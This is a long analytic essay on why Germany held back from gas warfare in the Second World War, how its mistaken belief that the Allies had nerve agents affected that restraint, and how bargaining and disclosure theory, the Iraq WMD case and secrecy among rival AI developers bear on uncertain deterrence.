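The model fits the German mistake less well. Its big power does not know whether a particular opponent is armed, but it correctly estimates the probability. Doubt can protect an unarmed state only because states in its position do sometimes arm. The model does not account for experts who credit a rival with a weapon mainly because they have it themselves, so Jervis's account of misperception better explains how the Germans arrived at their p. The Allied case also lacks the model's main benefit, which is that a small power that feels protected by doubt can avoid the cost of a weapon. The Allies did not know that they had this protection, and it was not why they went without nerve agents.

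## Whether the belief explains German non-use

The belief in Allied nerve agents was necessary to German restraint only if Hitler would have used gas without it, and sufficient only if it would have held him back even without supply problems or fear of the Allies' older gases. It may have been neither, and only added to a reluctance that had other causes.

Britain and the United States also refrained from using gas in Europe, although neither knew that Germany had a nerve agent. Germany used no gas in Poland in 1939, and SIPRI dates the German belief that the Allies had nerve agents to 1940. Armies, including Germany's, could therefore hold back without fearing enemy nerve agents. The belief could have become necessary to German restraint only later, when Germany had large stocks of tabun and was losing the war.

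### Fast offensives

In the early years gas did not suit the way Germany fought. General Ochsner of the chemical troops, quoted by SIPRI, explained that the plan for invading the Soviet Union was for armoured forces to break through, surround entire army groups and drive on towards Moscow and the industrial centres. Gas would have slowed them down and put more strain on a supply service that already had to deal with poor railways, bad roads and great distances. He thought the same was true of the summer offensive of 1942.

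This explains German non-use well for the first three years of the war, but not for the retreat that followed. A retreating army can contaminate the ground it leaves, and Kleber and Birdsell judge that by 1944 gas would have been decidedly to Germany's advantage, especially on the coast.

According to Ochsner, some officers suggested gassing Soviet partisans in their tunnels, caves and bunkers. He agreed that this would have worked and saved German lives, but he rejected it because it would have given enemies with far greater resources an excuse to use gas on every front and perhaps on Germany itself. The partisans had no gas, so his objection rested entirely on how others might retaliate.

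### Mustard gas and phosgene on German cities

SIPRI considers fear of retaliation the main restraint on Germany once it had lost control of the air, and Speer's testimony supports this. Allied mustard gas and phosgene alone were enough to cause that fear.

In October 1943 a British raid on Kassel killed more than 5,000 people, most of them by carbon monoxide and lack of oxygen in the fires. The bodies had turned such strange colours that the authorities first thought the RAF had dropped gas. According to an account that SIPRI quotes, they began preparing to retaliate, and stopped only when post-mortems showed the mistake. Ambros had told Hitler five months earlier that tabun was known abroad. If the account is right, the Germans were unwilling to start a gas war but were apparently still ready to retaliate with gas, despite that warning and Allied air power.

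Fear of retaliation did not protect cities from ordinary bombs, which weakens it as an explanation for the non-use of gas. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, compares gas with bombing civilians and sinking merchant ships without warning, two other kinds of warfare that governments had condemned between the wars. Both sides began the war by limiting all three, and could expect retaliation if they broke the limits. On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and bombed the city by accident. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, about a hundred bombers set out for Berlin, and the restraint on bombing cities soon collapsed.

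Part of the difference is probably that air forces expected to gain something from bombing. SIPRI doubts that gas would have added much to a bombing campaign, because it could not destroy factories or railways and may not have killed more people than incendiaries. A threat of retaliation is more likely to deter the use of a weapon that offers little advantage. But gas did offer Germany some advantage on the beaches of Normandy, so this explanation is weakest for the case in which the belief in Allied nerve agents might have mattered most.

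### Horses, clothing and bleach

The German army also had reason to fear gas at the front. By 1944 it had about six months' supply of chemical weapons, according to SIPRI, but was drastically short of protective equipment. A shortage of casein, a milk protein, delayed production of clothing to protect against mustard gas. Mica, sheet metal and asbestos for masks were scarce, as was chloride of lime for decontamination. As petrol ran out, the army relied more on horses, but it didn't have enough rubber to make respirators for them. Göring, the head of the German air force, reportedly said after his capture that the danger to the horses had been a strong reason not to start gas warfare.

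A captured German general told an American chemical officer that Allied protective equipment was far better than Germany's, and Kleber and Birdsell agree with him. An exchange of mustard gas at the front would therefore probably have hurt the Germans more than the Allies, even if no Allied bomber had attacked a city.

Göring and the general were both explaining the decision after the event, and neither the problem with horses nor the shortage of protective clothing seems enough to explain it. A defender who contaminates a beach does not have to move through it. German soldiers still had good protection in 1943, which suggests that the shortages were less serious than they sound, or that they became much worse within a year.

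The equipment shortages that later made gas less attractive were also partly a matter of choice, because few people had wanted gas earlier. When Germany began to ration industrial supplies in 1941, it generally started with chemical warfare items, which a government that expected to fight with gas would hardly have done.

### An army that did not want the weapon

Frederic Brown, whose 1968 study dealt mainly with American policy, thought this lack of interest was a more important restraint than fear of retaliation. *Why Not Poison?*, Meselson's 1969 review of the book, sets out the argument. Officers who remembered the First World War saw gas as an extra burden. It replaced no other weapon, its supplies had to compete with everything else, and clearing a single mile of road was a "stupendous undertaking". So they did not prepare to use it, and without preparation the proposal to start gas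 warfare did not reach the civilians who could have approved it.

Meselson, a Harvard biologist, calls it "almost axiomatic" that an army must accept a weapon and prepare for it before using it. That makes the theory hard to reject, but less informative than it looks, because it doesn't explain why the army was not prepared.

Some German evidence supports Brown's view. A civilian expert closely involved in the German programme wrote afterwards that most generals did not understand gas warfare and did not try to. But the rest of his explanation fits Germany badly. Germany had gas-filled munitions and a working tabun factory, and its leaders did consider gas. Hitler discussed it with Ambros for an hour in May 1943, and civilians such as Goebbels and Ley wanted to use it. The generals' indifference explains why they did not ask for gas, but not why Hitler refused the people who did.

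Legro makes a related argument about organisational culture, by which he means a military service's beliefs about the best way to fight. A service tends to treat an enemy's accidental use of a forbidden weapon as a reason to escalate if the weapon fits those beliefs, and to play the accident down if it does not. The RAF had believed in strategic bombing since the First World War, and it was ready to retaliate when bombs fell on London.

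The British army disliked gas and behaved differently. In late 1940 it heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, and the British commander in the Middle East suggested threatening retaliation. The War Office refused, and decided that Britain would not publicize any Italian use of gas. In 1942 the army chose to ignore good evidence that Japan was using gas in China. At the time it could argue that India was vulnerable to Japanese retaliation, but by 1944 India was no longer at risk and the British chiefs of staff still would not accept the evidence.

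Legro argues that Germany's way of war also discouraged the use of gas, which agrees with Ochsner's account of the armoured offensives. In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro argues that, in the war as a whole, military cultures like this did more than the balance of power or international norms to determine what states wanted to limit.

The theory has two difficulties when applied to Germany in 1944. First, the army was by then mostly defending, which is when mustard gas is useful, although it may have kept habits of thought from earlier campaigns. Second, the article is about accidents, whereas using gas at Normandy would have required a deliberate decision, and Hitler was quite capable of overruling his generals.

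If Brown or Legro is right, the mistaken belief about nerve agents contributed less to German non-use. Generals who already disliked gas would have welcomed another argument against it without examining it closely.

### The norm against gas

Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, object that deterrence takes for granted what most needs explaining, which is why the fear of gas restrained states more than the fear of incendiary bombs or submarine attacks. They trace the difference to 1899, when a conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No such shells existed yet, and the delegates accepted the ban largely because it seemed unimportant. Drafters of later treaties presented them as confirming an existing rule. By 1939 politicians had been treating gas as a special kind of wrong for forty years, and this helped to stop armies from adopting it as a normal weapon.

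SIPRI likewise doubts that legal restraints had much direct influence on decisions during the war, but thinks they mattered earlier because they slowed the acceptance of gas. Both sides had large quantities of irritant munitions, some of them effective against tanks, and neither used them in Normandy. This fits a norm against gas as such, because irritant shells were less terrible than other gas weapons but would still have blurred the line between gas and no gas. Fear that any gas might start a general gas war would have produced the same result, so the non-use of irritants does not show that the norm was responsible.

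The norm is hardest to apply to Hitler. Kleber and Birdsell say that the German High Command expected international outrage if Germany used gas first, but they doubt that this would have mattered much if the military situation had been favourable. Germany was meanwhile murdering Jews with gas, so it was not a horror of killing people with poison that held Hitler back on the battlefield. Moon, in *Pressing at the Limits*, describes how the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff in September 1944 to threaten Germany with gas unless the killing stopped.

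Price and Tannenwald have a partial answer, because they do not claim that the norm protected everybody equally. Europeans had long applied it mainly to wars between states they considered civilised, and Italy defended its use of gas in Ethiopia on the ground that Ethiopia was not one. This double standard could have restrained Germany from using gas against Britain. It explains much less convincingly why Germany did not turn to gas warfare against the Soviet Union, where it disregarded most other limits.

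Their best-known example against deterrence is also weaker than they suggest. They write that the United States did not use gas against Japan "even though there was no threat of retaliation". SIPRI shows that American leaders did worry about Japanese gas attacks on civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. General Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, said that Churchill and the British had opposed using gas against Japan because Germany might then use it on England. Göring confirmed under interrogation that Germany would have done so.

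A recent statistical study by Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar found that a norm explained the decline of gas warfare between states better than deterrence did. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* replies that the study presented some of its data and the rival explanations inaccurately. Even a sound statistical result would be weak evidence about a single decision by Hitler.

### Hitler's aversion

SIPRI reports that German military circles assumed before the war that Hitler's dislike of gas would prevent Germany from using it first. Kleber and Birdsell treat this dislike as a constant restraint, and Ambros also said that Hitler did not want to use gas. If that is right, the belief in Allied nerve agents could have done little more than confirm a decision Hitler had already made.

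The popular article *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* says that senior officers urged Hitler to use sarin from early in the war. If so, his aversion to gas had to withstand more pressure. The claim is doubtful, because Germany had almost no sarin and the advocates of gas whom Speer named were all party leaders, not military officers. The 12,000 tons mentioned in the article must have been tabun.

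Hitler's complaint in May 1943 that Germany had too little gas is consistent with his dislike of it, because he could have wanted a large stock for retaliation only. He had told the Reichstag on 1 September 1939 that whoever fought with poison gas would be fought with it.

The last months of the war provide a better test, though the evidence conflicts. SIPRI mentions a fair amount of inconclusive evidence that Hitler authorised chemical weapons in 1945, but also writers who say he refused to the end. If he authorised them, neither his aversion nor his belief about Allied nerve agents was enough to stop him, since nobody is known to have corrected that belief. The collapse of transport, or subordinates who did not carry out the order, must then have prevented their use. If he refused, his aversion looks stronger, because by then he had little left to protect from retaliation.

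### Normandy in June 1944

If Hitler had become convinced in the spring of 1944 that the Allies had no nerve agents, and nothing else had changed, would he have used gas against the landings?

Germany could have gained a great deal by using gas against the landings. Ochsner thought that it could have made whole sectors of the coast impassable, or at least untenable until the invaders had decontaminated them. Decontamination specialists, vehicles and chemicals would have had to cross the Channel in place of fighting troops, and the invaders' morale would have suffered. He could not predict the details, but expected the results to be "definitely" in Germany's favour. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces in the landings, thought that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas on Omaha Beach would have been decisive.

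Persistent gas here means something like mustard gas, which Germany had possessed since before the war. Tabun might have killed many men in the first hours, before they had put on their masks, but much of the advantage that Ochsner and Bradley described did not depend on it. Hitler therefore held back from using familiar mustard gas on the beaches as well as tabun.

He would also have had to decide early. SIPRI says Germany kept its chemical weapons inside its own borders throughout the war so that no local commander could use them without permission. To have gas on the coast on 6 June, the Germans would have had to move it across France on railways that the Allies were bombing, without knowing where the landing would come. Ochsner expected no technical difficulties, which seems optimistic.

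The Allies planned to answer a German gas attack with two operations within 48 hours, each with 400 bombers carrying only gas. Kleber and Birdsell report that in May 1944 the American command took the threat seriously enough to send filled gas bombs to its airfields, so that a first retaliatory strike could follow within 24 hours. These preparations relied on the older gases, so Germany would have faced the same planned retaliation even if it had known that the Allies had no nerve agents.

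The Allies would almost certainly have retaliated for a gas attack on their main invasion, though Hitler might have hoped that they were bluffing. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* notes that American conduct sometimes conflicted with declared policy. The United States did not retaliate for Japan's continued use of gas in China, despite Roosevelt's warnings, or for the hydrogen cyanide grenades that Japanese soldiers threw at Americans on Guadalcanal in January 1943. But a few grenades used by desperate troops are not comparable to a gas attack on the main invasion, and this time the gas bombs were ready.

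The Germans believed that the Allies could use gas to inflict enormous loss of life over a long period, but the American part of such a campaign might have paused for some weeks. American planners thought that their air stocks in Europe would support only 14 operational days of gas warfare, which could have stretched over two to four weeks. Bringing in more of the main type of gas bomb would have taken about 45 days. Britain had its own gas, so attacks could have continued in the meantime.

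Germany was wrong about the quantity of ordinary gas as well as about nerve agents. Overestimating Allied stocks may well have been the more important error, because it exaggerated a real threat and did not depend on a guess about secret chemistry. Germany would still have made this error if it had known that the Allies had no nerve agents. Even with both errors corrected, Hitler would have faced the threat of 800 bomber loads of gas in two days, with millions of Germans lacking masks.

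Ochsner, who defended the decision not to use gas, seems to have considered the threat of Allied retaliation with the older gases reason enough. In terms of the inequality in the previous section, the harm from those gases alone would have outweighed the gain from first use.

Hitler may have discounted civilian deaths, since he kept fighting while incendiary raids burned German cities. If so, the threat of mustard gas against the cities would have deterred him less, but so would the threat of nerve agents. His indifference therefore does not make the mistaken belief much more important. The only added deterrent would have been the extra danger nerve agents posed to the army, and ordinary masks limited that danger.

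Hitler would therefore probably not have used gas at Normandy even if he had known that the Allies had no nerve agents, but he would have had one fewer reason not to. If the chance of a gas attack was one in twenty, it might have become one in ten. These figures are guesses, but a gas war would have killed so many people that even a small reduction in the risk mattered.

### Evidence that would make the belief decisive

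To show that the belief was decisive, historians would need evidence that Hitler was willing to risk Allied retaliation against Germany with mustard gas and phosgene, but not with nerve agents. Such evidence could be a General Staff paper that estimated the losses from retaliation with the older gases and recommended first use anyway, or an order to send tabun to France that was cancelled because of a warning about Allied nerve agents.

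No direct evidence has come to light that the belief kept Germany from using gas. Speer and Ochsner did not mention Allied nerve agents in their explanations, and Kleber and Birdsell mention the belief only briefly, among many other reasons. Judging by the surviving evidence, the belief was probably a minor contributing cause. It was not sufficient and probably not necessary.

The argument that the belief played a larger role is strongest for the spring of 1943, a year before the Normandy landings. Germany had some tabun by then and had not yet lost its advantage in attacking cities with gas. Retaliation with older gases would have done Germany less harm than it would a year later, so a mistaken fear of nerve agents could have mattered more to the decision. Ambros also spoke to Hitler that spring. But it is unclear what Germany would have gained from using gas then, with no invasion to repel.

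### The belief as a reason to make tabun

The same belief may have encouraged Germany to produce nerve agents, as SIPRI implies in an unsourced remark about the tabun and sarin factories of 1940. A government that fears nerve agents too much to start a gas war may still want its own to retaliate with.

Other accounts explain the German programme without this motive. The High Command ordered the full-scale tabun factory in 1939, before the date SIPRI gives for the belief. Tabun was far deadlier than anything else the Germans had, which would have been reason enough to make it, whatever they believed about foreign research.

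Hitler's own words are a further difficulty. According to Ambros, Hitler called tabun a German monopoly in May 1943. If he believed this, he was not having it made because the enemy had it. Some of the experts may have had that motive in 1940, but Hitler apparently did not share it.

The belief more plausibly explains why Germany continued and expanded production after that conference. Germany began its large sarin factory in September 1943, four months after Ambros's warning, and in October 1944 Hitler insisted that gas production continue whatever happened. The timing fits, but sarin was also deadlier than tabun, and Hitler may simply have wanted a bigger stock of everything.

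If SIPRI is even partly right, the belief helped create the danger it is supposed to have protected the Allies from. Every additional ton of tabun let Goebbels and Ley press for a larger gas attack, which would have done more harm if Hitler had ever agreed. The effect of correcting the German experts would therefore have depended heavily on timing. Learning in 1940 that the Allies had no nerve agents might have led Germany to produce less tabun, though it probably would not have given up a weapon it valued for other reasons. By 1944 Germany had already stockpiled the tabun, so the correction would only have removed a reason not to use it.

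## What happens when the truth about a rival's capability comes out

If the belief in Allied nerve agents helped to hold Germany back, better German intelligence would have made a gas attack more likely. This can be true even though, in the standard view in political science, states go to war partly because they know too little about each other. A state can mistakenly think a rival is stronger than it is, as well as weaker.

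### How Germany could have found out

A spy in the Cambridge laboratory might well have made the error worse, by correctly reporting that British chemists were secretly making organophosphorus compounds, that these blocked the same enzyme as tabun, and that the Americans were reading the results. To correct the belief, the spy would also have had to know that no other Allied laboratory had found anything much stronger than DFP. A spy who could see what the American arsenals produced would have been more useful, because the Allies could not have used nerve agents that they were not manufacturing. But even that spy could have refuted only the belief that the Allies had nerve agents ready, not Ambros's warning that they could soon copy Germany's.

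Prisoners would have been poor evidence of whether the Allies had nerve agents. A captured Allied gas officer could have listed the gases he had learned to detect, and tabun would not have been among them. But the Germans had trained Moritz Ney, their own gas chemist in Metz, apparently without mentioning tabun. An interrogator who knew how Germany kept tabun secret would have had little reason to expect an Allied gas officer to know about an Allied nerve agent.

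Captured equipment would have been better evidence. The detector kit that the Americans introduced in 1943 had no test for tabun, and German troops in Italy and France had chances to capture one. An army that had nerve agents, or expected to meet them, would normally want its men to be able to detect them. Masks would have revealed much less about the Allies' lack of preparation, because the ordinary Allied mask gave fair protection against tabun.

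The June 1942 issue of Tactical and Technical Trends might have been the most revealing item, because it commented that American chemists knew of no practicable "nerve gas". A captured copy would have nearly answered the German experts' question. It would also have shown them that word of their secret had reached Washington, and a suspicious reader could have taken the denial for a cover story.

None of these clues would have been conclusive. The only conclusive test was to start a gas war and see whether the Allies replied with nerve agents. Without that test, a cautious planner would have needed several clues. In the earlier example, the planner held back as long as he put the chance that the Allies had nerve agents above 10 per cent. Suppose he starts at 50 per cent, and each clue is independent and twice as likely to turn up if the Allies have no nerve agents as if they have them. Three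 clues bring him down to 11 per cent, so he still holds back, and the fourth changes his decision. If he starts at 80 per cent, he needs six clues.

Even if Hitler had learned for certain that the Allies had no nerve agents, he would probably not have used gas in 1944, because they could have retaliated with mustard gas and phosgene. The truth would have mattered more to a planner who thought he could survive that retaliation.

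### Why ignorance usually makes war more likely

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that because war destroys lives and resources, both sides would have done better to agree on its outcome beforehand, whatever that outcome was. He therefore asks what stops rational leaders from finding such an agreement.

His example is two people dividing $100. Instead of agreeing, either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that leaves each of them more than $30. In general, if side A would win with probability p, and the costs of war to the two sides are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

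p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>

This range always exists if war causes any losses, the prize is divisible and neither side enjoys taking risks. Fearon mentions Hitler as a possible exception to the last condition.

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about p. If each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so any disagreement must come from private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or intentions that the other does not. In principle, they could end the disagreement by sharing what they know.

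Rival states often can't convince each other of their true strength, because each has a reason to mislead the other. A weak state wants to seem strong to get better terms, so a claim of strength proves nothing by itself. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warnings more believable by taking a step that a bluffing state would be reluctant to take, such as mobilising troops, but this can bring war closer.

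A strong state may also hide its strength. Before their 1904 war with Japan, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia made no real concessions because it did not believe Japan would dare to fight. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had said its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

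Private information does not always lead to war. Governments keep secrets from each other all the time, and they are mostly at peace. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that chance partly determines whether a particular crisis ends in war.

### Hidden weakness

Germany overestimated the Allies, the opposite of Russia's error about Japan, and Fearon's example works differently when the error is an overestimate. Suppose one side has only a 20 per cent chance of winning, but its rival thinks the chances are even. Fighting is worth $0 to the weak side (20 − 20), but the rival puts that value at $30. If the rival can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, he therefore asks for $70. The weak side accepts, and is $30 better off than if the rival had known the truth.

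When the truth comes out, the rival demands the whole $100, and the weak side gives up its share without a war because it has nothing to gain by fighting. Exposing a weakness leads to war only if something prevents a new bargain. For instance, the weak side may refuse terms it finds intolerable, or it may not trust the strong side not to demand more later.

In 1944 Germany and the Allies were already at war, and nobody was offering Germany anything in return for leaving its tabun in storage, so there was no bargain over gas to revise. If Germany had discovered that the Allies had no nerve agents, it could have exploited this only by using its own. The Allies therefore gained more from their weakness staying hidden than the weak side does in Fearon's example, at least if the older gases were not enough to deter Hitler.

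### When silence ought to give weakness away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a result about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. If sellers can prove their claims at no cost, those with good products will do so, and buyers will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, which seems to leave no way to hide a weakness.

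The same reasoning can apply to states. If five states have strengths of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and all keep quiet, an observer can only assume each has the average strength, 50. The two strongest therefore gain by proving what they have. The average of the remaining three is then 25, so the state with 50 proves its strength too. The average of the last two is 12.5, so the state with 25 has reason to do the same. Only the state with nothing stays silent, and observers can infer from its silence that it has nothing.

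By this logic, the Germans should have taken Allied silence about nerve agents as a sign that the Allies had none. But the logic holds only if a state can prove its strength without losing much of it. Suppose that proving a weapon exists lets the enemy prepare against it, which reduces the owner's strength by 60 points. The strongest state then ends up with 40 if it proves its strength, while observers credit it with 50 if it keeps quiet. No state reveals anything, and observers credit even the unarmed state with 50.

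The result also fails under wartime secrecy for other reasons. Germany could have proved that it had tabun by handing over a sample, but the Allies had no similar way to prove that they lacked nerve agents. The result also requires the observer to know that the silent party has understood the question, and the Allies did not mention nerve agents partly because they did not know that such weapons existed.

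### When states show a secret weapon

Strong states do sometimes give up secrecy. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that in long peacetime rivalries a state is more likely to reveal a hidden capability if it could replace it and the adversary would have trouble countering it. Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), illustrates the choice with Cold War cases. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost. But in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul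 their procedures quickly.

A state can also try to show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think that the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, by feeding Soviet intelligence enough truth to impress it, mixed with false details to mislead it. Part of the evidence comes from one of the deception's main planners, so it is a little uncertain whether the deception worked.

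Germany had good reason to keep tabun secret. It had no substitute in quantity, and if the Allies had learned of it, they could have improved their detectors and training long before they could produce a nerve agent of their own. The war also made secrecy more attractive. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) explains that states gain most from displaying their strength in peacetime, when they are trying to impress allies and rivals, but in wartime they prefer to save the advantage for battle.

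Germany's secrecy is harder to explain if its officials firmly believed that the Allies had nerve agents. If the Allies already had such weapons, they would have learned little from hearing that Germany did too, and Germany could have openly threatened to use tabun. Perhaps German officials wanted to hide how much they had, or kept the secret out of habit. But they may also have been less sure than Ambros sounded that the Allies had nerve agents.

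### Inspections that expose too much

A state can try to prove it has no weapon by inviting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why this often fails. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help the other side attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other. In their model, if inspection revealed nothing of military use, there would always be a deal that both sides preferred to an arms race.

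Britain faced this problem between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which the British did not want. In 1932 the Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little that promise was worth.

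This case of useful hidden weakness is better documented than that of the nerve agents, because the British knew about their weakness and wrote down why they were hiding it. But the secrecy also helped to prevent an agreement on land and air forces, and Britain later had to fight a rearmed Germany.

Carefully designed inspections can sometimes verify one fact about a rival's weapons without revealing others. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors look for medium-range missiles anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept this at its own sites. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of the permitted ones. No such arrangement was possible between Germany and the Allies during the war.

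### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq before 2003 is the best-known modern case of a country whose enemies overestimated its weapons. It had used chemical weapons heavily against Iran in the 1980s, but it lost most of its arsenal during and after the Gulf War of 1991. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in 2004 under Charles Duelfer that Iraq had been essentially free of militarily significant stocks by the mid-1990s.

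The report's chapter *Regime Strategic Intent* argues that Saddam Hussein let the doubt continue mainly because of Iran. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and that his arsenal had kept the American-led coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. He thought Iran hesitated because UN inspectors had not reached a clear conclusion. He compared inspections to a blow on a warrior's wrist, which can disable a strong arm. But he also needed to convince the UN that he had disarmed to get its economic sanctions lifted, and he never found a way to do that while keeping Iran in doubt.

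The evidence for a deliberate bluff is weaker than this summary suggests. Much of it comes from prisoners who feared prosecution. One of them, Ali Hassan al-Majid, recalled Saddam saying privately that the "better part of war was deceiving", but Saddam never discussed deception with him as a policy. A former minister thought Saddam was simply too proud to admit that he had no weapons of mass destruction. According to RFE/RL's coverage of Duelfer's findings, many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had them. If one of those officers had defected, he could have misled the Americans without meaning to.

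Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because Saddam was afraid of being overthrown or killed, not because he wanted to keep Iran guessing. The United States was trying to remove him, the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, and the organisation that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded him. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved his palaces or his security services. Fear for his life explains this pattern much better than a wish to keep Iran guessing, though that wish may explain why he was in no hurry to settle the remaining doubts.

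It is also unclear how well the doubt deterred Iran. In April 2001 Iran fired more than sixty missiles at a base of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group in Iraq. Iran did not invade, but Iraqi leaders thought the Iranian army was not ready to.

American officials reasoned much as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. They assumed that an innocent Iraq would be open, so they took its secrecy to mean that it had hidden weapons. They failed to see that openness could get Saddam killed even if he had nothing to hide. American intelligence had little direct evidence of current programmes. According to Coe and Vaynman, its conclusion in 2002 rested almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq was so good at concealment that analysts did not expect to find much. Like the Germans who supposedly noticed a gap in American journals, they could fit a lack of evidence into what they already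 believed. But they had better grounds for doing so, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years after 1991.

Coe and Vaynman are probably too optimistic in thinking that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if these had not endangered Saddam, and that there would then have been no war. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes how admitting more about past weapons made sanctions less likely to end, while continued denial also kept them in place. *Sanctions with Inspectors* adds that the United States could not credibly promise to leave Iraq unpunished if Iraq complied. Saddam therefore had reason to doubt that the truth would help him. He did let inspectors return in late 2002, and the United States invaded a few months later.

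Scholars also disagree about how far the overestimate caused the invasion. Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to remove the combined threat of Iraqi weapons and terrorism. If so, a convincing correction might have prevented the war. The other holds that the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. In that case, the supposed weapons were more of an opportunity than a reason, and it might have invaded anyway.

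### Why the same kind of error had opposite effects

If the first school is at least partly right, overestimating an enemy helped to start a war in Iraq, although it can only have restrained Germany. The main difference is that invading Iraq promised to remove the weapons that the Americans feared, while using tabun would have removed nothing. The earlier inequality, which set the gain from attacking (B) against certain retaliation (C) and the expected harm from the suspected weapon (pN), can include this. Let R be what the planner gains by destroying that weapon, or the programme behind it, if it exists. He attacks if

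B + pR > C + pN

A stronger belief in the weapon makes a planner more cautious if R is smaller than N, and more likely to attack if R is larger. Suppose B is 4, C is 8, N is 5 and R is 15. A planner who is sure there is no weapon does not attack, since 4 is less than 8. But he attacks once p rises above 0.4, and proof that the weapon does not exist would then stop him.

For Germany, R was about zero, because gas on the Normandy beaches would not have destroyed any factories in Britain or America. Ambros even warned that using the new gases would lead other countries to make them, so an attack might have created the danger it was meant to preempt. N also looked large, because Allied bombers could reach German cities. Iraq had no comparable way to strike American cities.

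R is largest when the feared weapon is still to come. Fearon's account of preventive war explains why. In a simple example, a strong state and a rival dispute a prize worth 1 a year. Each year counts 10 per cent less than the one before, so owning the prize for ever is worth 10. War would cost the strong state 2, and it has an 80 per cent chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth 8 − 2 = 6. If it expects the rival's new weapons to cut its chance to 50 per cent next year, war will then be worth only 5 − 2 = 3, and the rival can demand terms that leave it no more than that. Even if the rival gives up the whole prize this year, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the strong state attacks. If it expected no change in the balance, peace could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which is more than the 6 from fighting now, and it would have no reason to attack.

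In this example, the strong state acts on what it expects, so the rival need not be building anything. The rival would gladly promise not to use its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise. Many Americans saw Iraq this way, as a country that might soon have nuclear weapons. By contrast, the Germans who believed the Allies had nerve agents mostly feared retaliation if Germany used its own.

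Saddam was also in a harder position than the Allies because he had two enemies to consider. Doubt about whether Iraq had chemical weapons might have restrained Iran, which would have had to face them on the battlefield, but it gave the United States a reason to invade. Any proof that Iraq had none that was public enough to satisfy Washington would also have reached Tehran.

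## Uncertain deterrence between rival AI developers and AI systems

Germany and the United States each misjudged whether an enemy had a particular weapon. Rival AI developers, and the governments that depend on them, face a less definite question, because a company may already be using a powerful model internally, may still be training one, or may only be able to build one soon after it sees a reason to. As with nerve agents, a rival could be right about one of these and wrong about another.

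### How much rivals can see

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, by the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026), reports that in November 2026 the two American developers had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

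A company can hold back a model and still show what it can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Rivals learned that the model had the ability Anthropic chose to show, but not how to reproduce it or what else the model could do.

Companies have become less open about the models they do release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual survey, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from changes in the survey, which added several companies and, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, revised its criteria. But Meta, which was in both editions, fell from 60 to 31. Only seven of the thirteen companies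 submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The survey team prepared the other six, including those for Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing power used in training. A rival would particularly want to know about computing power because it roughly indicates how ambitious a project is. Even from a perfect score, a rival would learn little about a company's unreleased models, since the index assesses its flagship product.

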